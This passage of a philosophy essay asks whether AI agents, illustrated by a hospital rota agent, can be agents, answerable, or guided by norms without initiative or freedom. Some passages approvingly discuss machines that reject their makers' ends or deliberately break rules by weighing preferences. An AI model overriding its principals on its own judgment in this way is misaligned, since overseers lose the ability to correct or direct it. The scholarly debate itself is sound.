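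A woman whose parents were both nurses grew up hearing about their patients at dinner. At eighteen she chooses nursing over accountancy because she would rather relieve suffering than earn more. At thirty, worn out, she wonders whether that was a mistake, but she stays because she believes that a stranger's pain matters as much as anyone's. Perhaps she chose that belief too, after arguing about it with friends, because it seemed fairer than the alternatives. But she already cared about fairness, and if one keeps asking why, one reaches a small child who minded, without choosing to, when somebody else cried.

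Suppose the hospital lets the rota agent replace its goal. The agent considers two goals, the lowest cost and safe cover on every ward, and picks safe cover because it ranks outcomes by how patients fare. It got that ranking from its training. Its engineers could let it choose the ranking too, but it would need a further standard to choose by, which would come from its training or from them. They could instead have it pick a ranking at random, but Strawson calls it absurd to suppose that random factors, for which one is in no way responsible, could make one truly responsible for how one is.

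The nurse's series is longer and more complicated than the agent's, but both end in something unchosen. Strawson allows that people can change, but he argues that how they try to change, and how far they succeed, depends on what heredity and experience have already made of them.

Strawson concludes that nobody is truly responsible for anything, where true responsibility is the kind that would make it at least make sense to punish some people with eternal torment and reward others with eternal bliss. He grants that people can hardly help believing in it. For example, someone may be going to buy a cake with her last ten-pound note when she meets a person collecting for Oxfam outside the shop. She will feel that what she does next is entirely up to her, even if she accepts Strawson's argument.

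Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, replies that the demand for self-creation is too strong. He describes two citizens who pass a beggar. One had a good upbringing and stops to help, while the other had a bad one and walks on, though he would have stopped if he had been raised like the first. Most people give the first citizen more credit, even though he was lucky in his upbringing. Hartman admits that common sense also includes the idea that luck should make no difference to what anyone deserves. Because common sense supports both views, he argues, Strawson cannot base the demand for self-creation on it. Hartman seems right about everyday praise and blame, since patients can thank a nurse without first finding out who raised her.

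Whether Strawson or Hartman is right, the argument from assigned goals fails to distinguish the rota agent from the nurse. If Strawson is right, agents must choose their first standards to be truly responsible, and neither machines nor people can do that. If Hartman is right, people are responsible without having chosen their first standards, so the lack of such a choice cannot by itself disqualify a machine.

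Being deliberately given a goal does not by itself stop someone from being answerable for how they pursue it. People assigned the agent's goal on purpose, whereas the nurse picked up her values from life in general. But suppose her parents had decided before she was born that she would be a nurse, and had planned her whole upbringing around it. She would have reason to be annoyed with them, but she would still be answerable for how she treats her patients, unless the upbringing had left her unable to question it.

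### Three versions of the rota agent

If the source of an agent's first goals doesn't separate machines from people, something about its present relation to those goals might, or something about how it came to have them. Philosophers have suggested that the agent must endorse its desires, that nobody may have manipulated it into having them, or that it must be able to revise its ends for reasons. It helps to try these suggestions on three versions of the rota agent:

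- *Fixed.* The agent seeks the lowest cost, and nothing that happens while it runs can change this.
- *Revisable by instruction.* The agent adopts whatever goal an authorised manager types in, such as short journeys for staff.
- *Revisable by reflection.* The agent can conclude that the lowest cost is not worth seeking for its own sake, and replace it.

The first suggestion goes back to Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which compares two addicts. One craves a drug but wants some other desire to move him, so when the craving wins, it moves him against his will. The other has the same craving but doesn't care which of his desires wins. Frankfurt called such a creature a wanton and thought it lacks something essential to persons. On this view, the nurse's concern for the sick is her own because she wants it to guide her, regardless of who gave it to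 her. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, whom Hakli and Mäkelä quote, similarly defined autonomy as a capacity to reflect on one's first-order desires and either identify with them or change them.

The fixed rota agent is at best a wanton, because it has a goal but no attitude towards having it. Programmers could easily add a component to examine the goal and report approval, but if the component would have approved of any goal they typed in, its approval is worthless. One could require it to approve for reasons, but Beth also has reasons for approving of her goals. The brainwashers changed the values she reflects with, so her reflection supports the life they chose for her. Frankfurt accepted this sort of consequence, and thought it didn't matter how a person came by the desires she identifies with. Anyone who thinks that the dean wronged Beth by taking over her life, and that she is now less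 autonomous than Ann, must hold that autonomy requires more than endorsement.

Mele's account adds a condition about the agent's history. The fixed agent fails Mele's standard because it had its goal before it could control anything and cannot shed that goal. The agent that follows instructions is even more like Beth, whom the dean had brainwashed, since a manager can give it a goal just by typing. That goal is easy to change, but the agent cannot shed its disposition to adopt whatever the manager types.

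The reflective agent is harder to classify, and another of Mele's cases fits it better. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, knows everything about its state and laws. She designs a zygote to grow into a man called Ernie, who will perform a certain action thirty years later. In a passage John Martin Fischer quotes in *Zygote Argument Remixed*, Mele stipulates that Ernie is mentally healthy, self-controlled and good at deliberating, and has no compelled attitudes. Many people still feel that Ernie isn't responsible for the action. Mele then sets out an argument that Ernie's zygote doesn't differ significantly from anyone else's in a deterministic universe, so nobody there is responsible either.

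People who think responsibility is compatible with determinism can deny that Diana's plan excuses Ernie, or they can say that her plan makes him a special case. The first reply seems better, because Ernie would have lived the same life and weighed the same reasons if lightning had happened to assemble the same zygote. Diana's plan makes her responsible along with him.

Ernie's case also shows a gap in the argument that robots cannot be responsible because engineers designed them. Diana designed Ernie as thoroughly as any engineer designs a robot, but he has no compelled attitudes, so he passes the test of authenticity that Hakli and Mäkelä borrow from Mele. A reflective rota agent that could give up any of its goals would pass too. If it could not give up the standards it uses when reflecting, it would pass only in part, as most people would.

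In *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021), Fischer agrees with Mele that responsibility depends on history, but he would make the condition positive by requiring the right kind of past rather than just the absence of manipulation. A reflective artificial agent could lack compelled attitudes from the moment someone switched it on, but it would not yet have a past. Under a positive condition, it could become responsible only after it had lived with its goals for a while.

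How an agent acquired her values does seem to matter, but perhaps only because it can deprive her of the chance to keep or reject them for reasons. Suppose Beth learns ten years later what the dean did. By then she is fully able to give up her new values. She takes a year off, tries her old life, compares the two and goes back to twelve-hour days. It would be odd to say that she still lacks autonomy because of how she acquired her values, since she has regained the chance the brainwashers took from her.

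### Revising ends for reasons

This leaves the ability to revise ends for reasons, which is what the soldier's son used. The rota agent shows why it can be hard to tell whether a system has it. Suppose the cheapest rota saves £40,000 a year on temporary staff but exhausts the nurses, so that four of them leave. If each costs £12,000 to replace, the hospital loses

$$4 \times 12{,}000 - 40{,}000 = 8{,}000$$

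pounds a year, and even the fixed agent will abandon that rota once it works this out. It has changed its means and kept its goal. If each replacement cost only £5,000, the rota would save £20,000 overall, and the fixed agent would go on exhausting the nurses. An agent that had revised its end would stop in this case too, because the nurses were exhausted.

Programmers could imitate the result by adding a penalty for exhaustion, just as they penalize hours above 48. So the agent must also be able to weigh considerations that nobody assigned a penalty in advance. For instance, if it noticed that one nurse always got the shifts the others had refused, it would have to be able to count that against the rota as unfair.

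An agent with several final goals can revise one of them in light of the others, despite the regress. If one master goal governed every change, then an agent that stopped minimizing cost for the sake of patients would have had their good as its final goal all along. But people mostly have several final goals and no fixed way of weighing them against each other. The nurse cares about her patients, her children and fairness, and can question any one of these in light of the other two. She can't question them all at once, as Strawson's true responsibility would require, but she doesn't need to do that to revise one. The regress doesn't rule out building a machine that works the same way.

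The three suggestions give these results:

| | Fixed goal | Revisable by instruction | Revisable by reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | No, unless programmers build in an approval | No, it adopts the goal without assessing it | Yes, if it approves of the goal it keeps |
| Unmanipulated history | No, it cannot shed the goal | No, it cannot shed its obedience | Yes, for the goals it can shed |
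| Revision for reasons | No, it revises only its means | No, it revises on command | Yes, within the limits of its other standards |

The middle column shows why goal choice should not be measured by how often goals change. The second agent may have a new goal every week, but if a manager told it to save money by leaving the children's ward unstaffed at night, it would adopt that goal as readily as any other. A nurse given the same order could refuse, even if she keeps the same final goals all her life.

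An agent may be answerable even if it cannot revise its goals. Suppose the nurse cares so deeply about her patients that she could never stop. She can still refuse a patient who begs for a dangerous dose of morphine, because she sees why she shouldn't give it, and people would hold her to account if she gave in. A kleptomaniac has a good claim to be excused if his urge to steal persists whatever reasons he has against it and he cannot resist it. Neither can get rid of the desire, so the difference must be that reasons control what the nurse does about hers.

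Premise 2 is therefore too strong. A goal can be an agent's own, for the purposes of answerability, if the agent can recognise reasons against pursuing it and act on them. Choosing the goal is only one way to meet this condition, which is close to the weaker reading of Korsgaard's self-legislation. A fourth rota agent might be unable to give up the goal of low cost but decline to pursue it on certain nights because doing so would endanger patients. This agent would have a better claim to be answerable than the agent that obeys instructions, even though it would have less choice of goals.

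### Machines that reason about ends

Some philosophers want engineers to build agents of the reflective kind. *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* (Wright and Sparks, 2023) starts from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's criticism of what he calls the standard model, in which people give a machine a fixed objective to optimise. Russell compares the danger to that of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. He proposes that machines should pursue human objectives while remaining uncertain what those are. Such a machine has a reason to ask before it acts and to let people switch it off.

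A rota agent on Russell's model would question whether "lowest cost" is all the manager wants. It might notice that she pays extra whenever a nurse looks exhausted, infer that she cares about more than money, and check with her. This improves on the agent that follows instructions. But if she did want the cheapest rota regardless of the harm to staff, the agent would give it to her.

Wright and Sparks think a machine should also be able to judge whether an end is good. In their view, a machine that efficiently pursues pointless ends isn't really intelligent, even if people wanted those ends. They think machines should respond to normative reasons, the considerations that actually count for or against adopting an end. Elsewhere, Sparks and Wright (2023) outline a model of rational agency inspired by Aristotle, which they offer to designers as an alternative to the economic model.

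The regress applies to this proposal, since the machine would judge ends by standards it got from its makers or its training data. Wright and Sparks can accept this, because people judge ends by standards they got from parents and teachers. It is harder for them to explain how a machine could tell a normative reason from a consideration that its training merely taught it to favour. The nurse can make mistakes about this too, but she can test her standards against each other, against new cases and against what other people tell her, and she sometimes finds that her upbringing misled her. A machine would need to be able to do something similar, including discovering that its makers were wrong.

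A machine that can reject its makers' ends for good reasons may also reject them for bad ones, and do so confidently. Wright and Sparks hope that uncertainty will help here too. They agree with Russell that a machine should be unsure about ends, but they think their account, unlike his, can explain what kind of uncertainty it needs. A machine that takes seriously the question of what is worth doing has reason to doubt its own answer, and so to listen to people who disagree. How far it should defer to them depends on how reliable its judgement is, which neither the machine nor its makers could easily establish.

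Wright and Sparks don't claim that such a machine would be autonomous in Kant's sense, and they say machines may never be capable of the freedom this requires. The machine would not need Kantian autonomy to be answerable if answerability needs only that reasons can control how an agent pursues its goals. It would still need to recognise the reasons as reasons, and Keshet's doubts about whether anything means anything to such a system would apply to it as much as to the agent with a fixed goal.

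## Can there be agency without initiative or freedom?

The examples that make initiative and freedom look essential to agency mostly involve working adults, such as nurses and pharmacists, who start things, weigh reasons and sometimes change their aims. An objector can reply that these abilities are features of an unusually rich form of agency, not requirements for agency in general. Similarly, people communicate in sentences, but bees communicate without them. If simpler agents can lack initiative and freedom, perhaps a machine can also be an agent without them.

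To assess the objection, one needs a definition of a simple agent, and the literature offers several that disagree with one another.

### The matchbox machine

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, propose three guidelines for agency. An agent is *interactive* if it responds to a stimulus by changing its state, *autonomous* if it can also change its state without a stimulus, and *adaptable* if it can change the rules by which its state changes. An email filter that blocks an incoming message is interactive. If it also tidies its quarantine folder when no mail is arriving, it is autonomous. If it starts to let newsletters through because the user keeps moving them out of quarantine, it is adaptable.

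Whether something meets the guidelines depends on the *level of abstraction*, which is the set of features that an observer chooses to consider. One example is a machine that learns to play noughts and crosses, which the computer scientist Donald Michie described in 1961. It consists of about 300 matchboxes, one for each position on the board. Each box contains beads, with a different colour for each possible move. The operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position and makes that move. After a win, the operator adds three beads of the winning colour to each box used in the game. After a draw, the operator adds one, and after a loss, removes the drawn bead.

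Suppose a box starts with four red beads and four blue ones, so the chance of drawing red is 50 per cent. If the machine draws red and wins, the chance rises to 7/11, or about 64 per cent. If it draws red and loses, the chance falls to 3/7, or about 43 per cent. After enough games the machine stops losing.

A person who watches a single game sees the machine respond to its opponent but not change how it plays. A person who watches a whole tournament sees it improve, so at that level it is adaptable and therefore an agent. A person who can look inside the boxes sees one fixed procedure for drawing, adding and removing beads. The apparent new rule is only a change in the contents of the boxes, so at this level the machine isn't an agent.

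The rota agent may also fit two descriptions. The ward manager notices that it has become better at guessing which nurses will accept a Sunday shift, while an engineer sees a table of past replies and a fixed rule for consulting it. Floridi and Sanders can accept both descriptions, since one level may suit the manager's purposes and another the engineer's. But a nurse's right to demand a justification from the software can't depend on whether she has read the code. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* raises a similar objection from the designer's point of view. It argues that if an unmodifiable table controls an artificial agent, the agent is not a moral agent at the designer's level, and the designer bears full responsibility for what it does.

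The autonomy guideline requires only a minimal kind of initiative. The lamp that lights up when an atom decays would satisfy it if the atom counts as part of the lamp. Floridi and Sanders don't require free will, even for moral agents. They think artificial agents already have as much freedom as they need, which is the conditional ability to do otherwise.

### The robot and the bottle

Christian List and the philosopher Philip Pettit define agency by what is inside the agent. As Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, reports List's version, an intentional agent has:

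- representational states, which encode how things are;
- motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be;
- a capacity to interact with its environment on the basis of these states.

Pettit illustrates the idea with a robot from the book he and List published in 2011. When a bottle is lying on its side, the robot has to set it upright, whatever the bottle's size, shape, distance and direction. To do this, it must register the details of each situation and adjust its movements to them. A mechanical arm that swept through the same arc every ten seconds might set a few bottles upright by luck, but it wouldn't be an agent.

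The robot needs no initiative to be an agent, and could stand idle until somebody knocked a bottle over. The definition doesn't mention freedom either. If List is right that explaining behaviour by goals presupposes that the agent had alternatives, many agents will have some freedom, but that follows from how we explain agents and isn't part of what makes something an agent.

List and Pettit developed their account mainly for groups. A company's accounts and forecasts represent its situation, its business plan sets out its goals, and its staff carry out the plan. List holds that companies are literally agents, because social science could not otherwise make sense of what they do. Fourie contrasts this view with an objection by Manuel Velasquez, which applies the demand for a source to groups. Velasquez argues that a company's actions always originate in its members and that the company has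 intentions only in an "as-if" sense.

A standard reply uses the example of a board of three directors who agree to open a clinic if there is enough demand and enough staff. The first director believes both conditions hold, the second doubts that there are enough staff, and the third doubts the demand. Two of the three accept each condition, so a company that votes on the conditions separately will open the clinic, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't. The decision came from the members' votes but differs from what most of them favoured, which gives some reason to attribute it to the company. Velasquez could still say that only the members acted.

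### Agency as a profile

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for a single line between agents and everything else. Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes agency along five dimensions:

- *Goal-directedness.* The system aims for certain states in many kinds of situation and maintains them when something disturbs them. As with Dennett's intentional stance, the test is whether attributing the goal is useful.
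- *Autonomy.* The system functions without anyone else's deliberate intervention. At the minimal level it can start its own behaviour, as animals do. At a high level it also relies more on learning than on what its designer built in, and can develop goals that the designer did not give it.
- *Efficacy.* Its behaviour affects the world without help from others. A system that merely gives information to a person, who then acts, lacks efficacy. A system that acts under human supervision has a little.
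- *Planning.* It can make decisions that depend on one another over a long period. The minimum is a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, which means treating something as worth having because of what it leads to.
- *Intentionality.* It acts for reasons. Dung proposes that a system does so if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them.

Initiative therefore falls under autonomy. Dung's example of a system without initiative was ChatGPT, which did nothing until someone typed a prompt. No separate dimension covers the power to determine one's own ends, but something like it appears at the high end of autonomy, where a system develops new goals, and in the reflection that intentionality involves.

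On Dung's account, agency requires only minimal goal-directedness, so a system that has a goal but no initiative is already a modest sort of agent. Dung imagines a robot that picks its movements at random. It starts its own behaviour and affects its surroundings, but it isn't an agent because its behaviour serves no goal. A pocket calculator isn't an agent either, because there is no state that it consistently acts to reach.

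Goal-directedness has degrees of its own. At the high level, a system represents what its actions would lead to and how valuable each outcome is, and chooses the action with the best expected result. A system under habitual control has instead learned which actions usually pay off. Suppose the rota agent must fill a shift. Booking a temporary nurse today costs £900. It could instead message a permanent nurse, who costs £300 and accepts half the time, but if she declines it must book somebody at the last minute for £1,000. The expected cost of messaging her is

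$$0.5 \times 300 + 0.5 \times 1000 = 650,$$

so the agent sends the message. If last-minute prices rise to £1,600, the expected cost becomes £950. An agent that works out the consequences will book the temporary nurse as soon as it learns of the new price. A habitual one will go on sending messages until several expensive evenings have changed its habit. Experimenters use the same idea to study animals when they make a reward less valuable and observe whether the animal stops working for it.

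Dung's account doesn't always allow one to rank two agents. If $a_1, \ldots, a_5$ are the values of system *A* on the five dimensions and $b_1, \ldots, b_5$ those of system *B*, then *A* is more of an agent overall only if

$$a_k \geq b_k \text{ for every } k, \quad \text{and } a_k > b_k \text{ for at least one.}$$

The rota agent plans a month ahead but starts only when someone clicks, while a bacterium moves unprompted but doesn't plan at all. Neither is more of an agent overall. In Dung's account, people with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, score low on efficacy and high on the other dimensions of agency.

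Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, rates systems on eight dimensions, including autonomy, which he defines as initiating actions without external prompting. His main example is a system that recommends videos and learns to maximise the time people spend watching. He rates it high on goal-directedness but only low to moderate on autonomy, because it acts only when a user prompts it. Crook argues that such a system can contribute to digital addiction despite its lack of initiative, partly because users don't recognise that it is pursuing a goal.

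Crook's explanation also suggests why initiative seems so important. People recognise agents by cues that include a body and self-propelled movement. These cues work well for dogs and strangers, but the recommender has no body and doesn't move. If Crook is right, people may believe that an agent must start things partly because of how they detect agents, which is weak evidence about what agents are.

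### Five cases

The table applies these definitions to the same five cases. The thermostat is an ordinary one that switches on a heater below 19°C, and the infant is eight months old.

| Case | Interactive, autonomous and adaptable? | Represents, wants and acts? | Profile on the five dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No, it follows a fixed rule and changes only when the temperature does | Only if a bent strip of metal represents the temperature | Minimal goal-directedness at most |
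| Bacterium | Yes, if the observer cannot see the chemistry that alters its responses | Only if its chemical states can represent and motivate | Minimal goal-directedness, autonomy and efficacy, but no planning or intentionality |
| Infant | Yes | Yes, when she sees a rattle, wants it and reaches for it | Clear goal-directedness and autonomy, some efficacy, perhaps a little planning, no reflection on reasons |
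| Company | Yes, when it revises its own strategy | Yes, unless only its members have real intentions | High efficacy and planning, and possibly intentionality if its board reviews its reasons |
| Rota agent | Yes for a manager who sees it learn, no for an engineer who sees a fixed rule | Yes, if its records and its cost target count | Goal-directedness, some efficacy and planning, little autonomy if a manager must start it, doubtful intentionality |

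The thermostat is the awkward case, but there are several ways to deny that it is an agent without appealing to freedom. The autonomy guideline clearly excludes it, and adaptability would too. List and Pettit could exclude it by requiring more of a representation, for instance that it combine with others to guide different kinds of behaviour. Dung could say that a simple description of the wiring predicts everything the thermostat does, so attributing a goal to it adds nothing.

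Initiative is thus necessary only on Floridi and Sanders's account, which requires very little of it. The enactive definition of Barandiaran and colleagues requires the agent to regulate its interaction with the environment, but not to initiate it. Freedom is necessary on Korsgaard's Kantian account, which concerns reflective beings. The philosopher Helen Steward argues that even fairly simple animals are agents because they settle what happens when they move, and that nothing could settle anything if determinism were true. If Steward is right, even agents that can't reflect must be free, and the objection fails for the freedom condition. But many people would still call a spider an agent if physicists proved determinism, which suggests that the ordinary concept of agency doesn't require determinism to be false.

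### Do the definitions admit too much?

Critics reply that these definitions are too broad to distinguish doing something from merely being where something happens. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, describes sceptics who compare saying that AI does things to saying that detergent cleans stains or volcanoes destroy villages, where the verbs are active but nobody thinks the detergent or the volcano has acted.

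Wong distinguishes two problems. The problem of action is to say when a stretch of behaviour is an exercise of a system's agency. A woman acts when she raises her hand to greet someone, but not when a magnetic pulse to her brain makes it rise. The problem of agenthood is to say whether the system can act at all. Philosophers have mostly skipped this problem because they started from healthy adults, who clearly can act. Wong argues that for infants and machines, we have to solve it before the problem of action.

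Defenders of the simple definitions can say that treating agency as a matter of degree preserves the distinctions their critics want. A simple definition may count both a thermostat and a nurse as agents, but a profile of their degrees of agency also records how much they differ. Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, take this approach to chatbots. They reject what they call the threshold model, on which a single sharp criterion separates agents from everything else, and are equally critical of a simple behaviourism that ignores the differences between people and artefacts.

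Degrees answer only half the objection, because they apply to systems, while the contrast between actions and events applies to behaviour. An adult scores high on every dimension, but when a doctor taps her knee, the kick is still something that happens to her. Her actions differ from her reflexes in how they come about. The simple definitions can also draw this distinction. When the rota agent books a nurse after comparing costs, the booking results from the process that makes the agent goal-directed. A duplicate message caused by a network fault does not. Similarly, the process that regulates temperature explains why a thermostat switches on the heater, but not why it falls off the wall. Detergent has no such process, because its behaviour doesn't adjust if the stain remains.

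Wong considers a similar pair of cases, an output that a system produces through learning and one caused by a glitch in its circuits. He warns that being able to tell them apart doesn't show that the first is substantially active. This is fair, but the critic must still say what else substantial activity involves. If it involves acting for reasons, the critic must explain why infants are agents. Wong notes that primitive actions, as Burge understands them, don't necessarily require reasons.

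Another worry is that the dispute is merely verbal. van Lier (2023), in *Introducing a four-fold way to conceptualize artificial agency*, thinks the choice of word matters because it defines the kind of system researchers are trying to build. In her account, a microscope that helps a scientist observe and a centrifuge that helps her intervene both have passive roles in an experiment. A system has an active role if it can observe and intervene by itself. Researchers have tried this in simulation with software that detects errors in a quantum computer and corrects them at once. An experimenter must also have the overall aim of learning how something behaves, but van Lier doesn't require this of a system with an active role, so a system can be active while serving only the scientists' purposes.

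van Lier recommends combining four ways of working out what "artificial agency" means. Gricean modelling, after the philosopher Paul Grice, imagines simple creatures and adds capacities to them one at a time. Analogical modelling compares the unfamiliar case with one that people understand better, while theoretical modelling builds a simplified model and studies how it behaves. To these, which she takes from earlier work by Matti Sarkia, she adds conceptual modelling, which examines how scientists actually use the term and compares this with what it means in the other three. A pluralist of this kind can agree that some useful concept of agency needs neither initiative nor freedom, without conceding that every useful concept does.

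### Two meanings of "minimal"

People who disagree about minimal agency sometimes mean different things by "minimal". An account can be minimal because it requires little cognition, so an agent needs no language, beliefs or self-awareness. It can also be minimal because it places few restrictions on where norms come from, so a goal supplied by a designer is as good as any other.

The enactive account is minimal only about cognition. A bacterium, which has no brain, is its standard example of an agent, but the account insists that the norm come from the agent's own organisation. Dung's account is undemanding in both respects at its lowest level, since a chess program can have the goal of capturing a queen. Popa's version of minimal agency, on which the goals may belong to the designers, is similarly relaxed. The two kinds of demand can come apart completely:

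| | Norm from the system's own organisation | Norm from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Simple cognition | Bacterium | Thermostat |
| Complex cognition | Nurse | Rota agent |

Systems become more capable further down the right-hand column, but greater capability does not satisfy the enactive condition. That is why, as Fourie reports, Barandiaran and Almendros can accept cells as agents and deny that current language models are. The fact that a language model is far cleverer than a bacterium does not refute them. But they cannot refute Dung by pointing out that a language model's goals came from engineers, because Dung holds that an account of agency should allow agents to originate in design as well as in evolution.

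The enactive condition is also distinct from the complaint about assigned goals, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose chemists built a working bacterium from scratch to clean up oil. They would have chosen its purpose and every part of it, but it would still need to keep its metabolism going, and poison would still be bad for it. It could therefore satisfy the enactive condition despite its history, because that condition concerns how the norm depends on the system now. The enactive account does not support the argument that machines cannot be agents *because people made them*.

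### From agents to moral agents

The objection succeeds against the argument that normative agents must start their own activity and act freely because all agents must. Under the definitions of List and Pettit and of Dung, an agent need not do both, and Floridi and Sanders accept only a very weak version of the requirement.

Normative agency may require initiative and freedom even if agency in general doesn't, just as a motor vehicle needs an engine even though not all vehicles do. A definition of agency isn't enough to determine any such additional requirements.

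Floridi and Sanders seem to go further by extending their account to moral agents. They count something as a moral agent if it is capable of actions that can cause moral good or evil. If one carer kills a patient and another cures her, both are moral agents, even if one is a machine. They then treat morality as a threshold on whatever the observer measures. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. If the threshold is 48 hours a week, a rota agent that assigns at most 47 hours would be good in this respect, but assigning a single 52-hour week would make it evil.

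This verdict shows only that the agent's conduct can be evaluated. Floridi and Sanders don't claim more, since they deliberately separate morality from responsibility. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* uses "moral agent" in the traditional sense of an agent that is accountable for its behaviour under moral standards, and treats whether an artificial agent is also a moral agent as a separate question. The traditional usage seems better here, because calling an agent "evil" suggests blame that Floridi and Sanders's definition doesn't support.

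Fourie points out that a newborn baby is a legal person, who can hold rights, but lacks the legal agency to make contracts. A company has both legal personhood and legal agency, so it can own property, sign contracts and be a defendant, but philosophers still dispute whether it is a moral agent. A society can therefore hold something liable without first settling whether it is morally answerable.

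The infant is the most instructive of the five cases for norms. She is an agent on all three definitions, but if she pulls her brother's hair, nobody asks her to justify it. An eight-month-old starts things all day, so lack of initiative can't explain this. She doesn't yet understand that pulling hair is wrong, so its wrongness can't be her reason for stopping.

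## Can a system be guided by norms without initiative or freedom?

An eight-month-old shows plenty of initiative, but norms don't guide her. Several accounts of what she lacks emphasise a commitment that survives pressure, an ability to reason about rules, a capacity to stop, or a place among people who hold one another to account. None of them includes initiative or choosing one's goals. If one of these accounts is right, norms might guide a system that acts only when prompted and pursues only the goals people gave it.

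### Commitment under pressure

Fleig-Goldstein's distinction between conformance and commitment fits in a small table:

| | Complies with the norm | Violates the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Committed to it | Praiseworthy | At first sight blameworthy |
| Not committed to it | Merely conforms | Incompetent, and not accountable |

A single rota shows which column the rota agent belongs in, but not which row. The row depends on what commitment involves. The philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, whom Fleig-Goldstein quotes, says that a committed person must be prepared to criticise herself or accept criticism when she falls short, and to try to do better. This readiness is hard to check in a machine, since software can easily print an apology. Fleig-Goldstein therefore proposes a behavioural test. A system is committed to a goal if and only if it has a *meta-reflective capacity* towards that goal, meaning that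 it keeps doing as well as it can when its limitations change.

Let *C* be the system's constraints, such as its memory, time and information. Let $S(C)$ be the strategies available to a system with those constraints, and $V(s)$ how well strategy *s* serves the goal. The system is *resource-rational* if its strategy satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_{s' \in S(C)} V(s').$$

An experimenter then changes *C* to *C*′. The system shows meta-reflection if its strategy is now the best one in $S(C')$, which may mean switching to a new one. For example, a chess program that looks five moves ahead may use the best rule of thumb for that depth. If engineers let it look fifty moves ahead and it keeps using the same rule when a better one is available, it fails the test.

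Suppose nurses may work at most 48 hours a week, and someone deletes one nurse's hours from the staff records. Software that only filters out weeks above the limit might treat the blank as zero and book her for another shift. An agent committed to the limit would notice the missing hours and ask how long she had worked, or choose someone else.

Commitments also vary in strength. The constraints under which a system fails to keep a commitment are the bounds of that commitment, and one system is more committed than another only if its bounds are a proper subset of the other's. A vegan who eats meat only when starving is more committed than one who also eats it to avoid offending a host. But if one vegan eats meat only when starving and another only to avoid offending a host, neither is more committed than the other. The rota software that puts a price on excess hours also has a bounded commitment,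 since it keeps the limit only until temporary nurses cost too much.

Experimenters mostly change a language model's constraints by changing the prompt. Fleig-Goldstein reports that GPT-3 often gave way when a user insisted that 3 + 3 is 7, whereas GPT-4 kept to the right answer. This counts as a genuine but bounded commitment to a norm of rationality. By contrast, some image generators drew an elephant when asked for a room without one, then apologised and drew another. The first mistake is compatible with commitment, but repeating it after every correction shows that the commitment is very weak at best.

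A system that acts only when prompted can pass this test, because the test consists of prompts. It can also have assigned goals, since the experimenter sets them. Only an *unbounded* commitment requires initiative. Fleig-Goldstein says that a system with such a commitment would work to expand its resources, since otherwise it wouldn't be doing its best. But accountability doesn't require an unbounded commitment. It requires that the failures be ones we can excuse, like missing a speed sign while another car overtakes dangerously, or forgive, like missing it because of stress at work. Repeated drunk driving, by contrast, suggests that the driver isn't competent at all.

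The test may be too easy to pass. A stream that finds a new way downhill when a boulder blocks it seems to pass, and Fleig-Goldstein accepts that one could credit it with a weak commitment. But however many boulders the stream gets round, a norm is never the reason it flows downhill. Bilgrami's condition excludes the stream because a stream can't accept criticism. In reply to a related worry about apologies, Fleig-Goldstein says that meta-reflection allows an agent to recognise its errors as errors. That is plausible for a model that corrects its arithmetic, but it can't follow from the definition alone if a stream meets the definition. Guidance therefore seems to need Bilgrami's condition as well. This still doesn't require much initiative, because accepting criticism is a response, and the self-criticism it involves can be as modest as the interpreter's correction of her own slip.

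### Agents that can decide to break a rule

In 1999, the computer scientists Castelfranchi, Dignum, Jonker and Treur described *deliberative normative agents*, which store norms explicitly and can decide to violate them. These agents treat norms as goals about their own reasoning. A norm can affect which goals an agent generates and pursues, and which plans it generates and chooses. For example, if the rota agent had a duty to report breaches, finding a 52-hour week would give it the goal of telling the ward manager, even though nobody had asked it to check. In such a design, initiative can result from having norms rather than being a precondition for having them.

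Srinivasa and Deshmukh (2021), in *Paradigms of Computational Agency*, ask whether an agent can be autonomous if rules dictate what it does. They answer that rules can set boundaries within which the agent acts at its own discretion. Deliberative normative agents can also choose whether to obey the rules. Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, defend this flexibility with the example of people who left home during a COVID lockdown because they felt they had to see their families.

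Winikoff and colleagues give a later procedure for such decisions. It applies to BDI agents, which choose plans on the basis of beliefs, desires and intentions. Their example is an agent that wants to get to work and can walk, drive, share a ride or take the train. Passengers must have a ticket or pay a fine. The procedure has four steps:

1. The engineers turn the norm into a goal with three possible plans: comply by buying a ticket, knowingly violate the norm, or do nothing because it doesn't apply.
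2. They link this goal to the point in the agent's other plans where compliance is possible. If only the station sells tickets, the choice has to come there.
3. They label each option with its relevant features. A ticket costs money but contributes to the public good, while travelling without one risks a fine and a loss of reputation.
4. When the agent runs, it compares the options according to its preferences and picks one.

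Suppose a ticket costs £3, the fine is £60, and inspectors check one passenger in fifty. The expected fine is £1.20, so an agent that cares only about money will travel without a ticket, while an agent that ranks the public good above small costs will buy one. Winikoff and colleagues deliberately avoid converting all these considerations into a single utility.

The 48-hour limit is harder to handle because it forbids a state of affairs rather than an action. To avoid that state, an agent would have to predict whether a series of bookings would lead to it, which BDI systems generally can't do. Winikoff and colleagues suggest forbidding the action that leads to the unwanted state. The rule would then be "do not book a shift that takes a nurse above 48 hours", which works for bookings but doesn't cover a swap that two nurses arrange between themselves.

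Engineers supply the agent's goals, norms and preferences, and the procedure runs only when the agent needs a plan. The agent has a conditional ability to do otherwise, but it doesn't need to be able to set its own goals.

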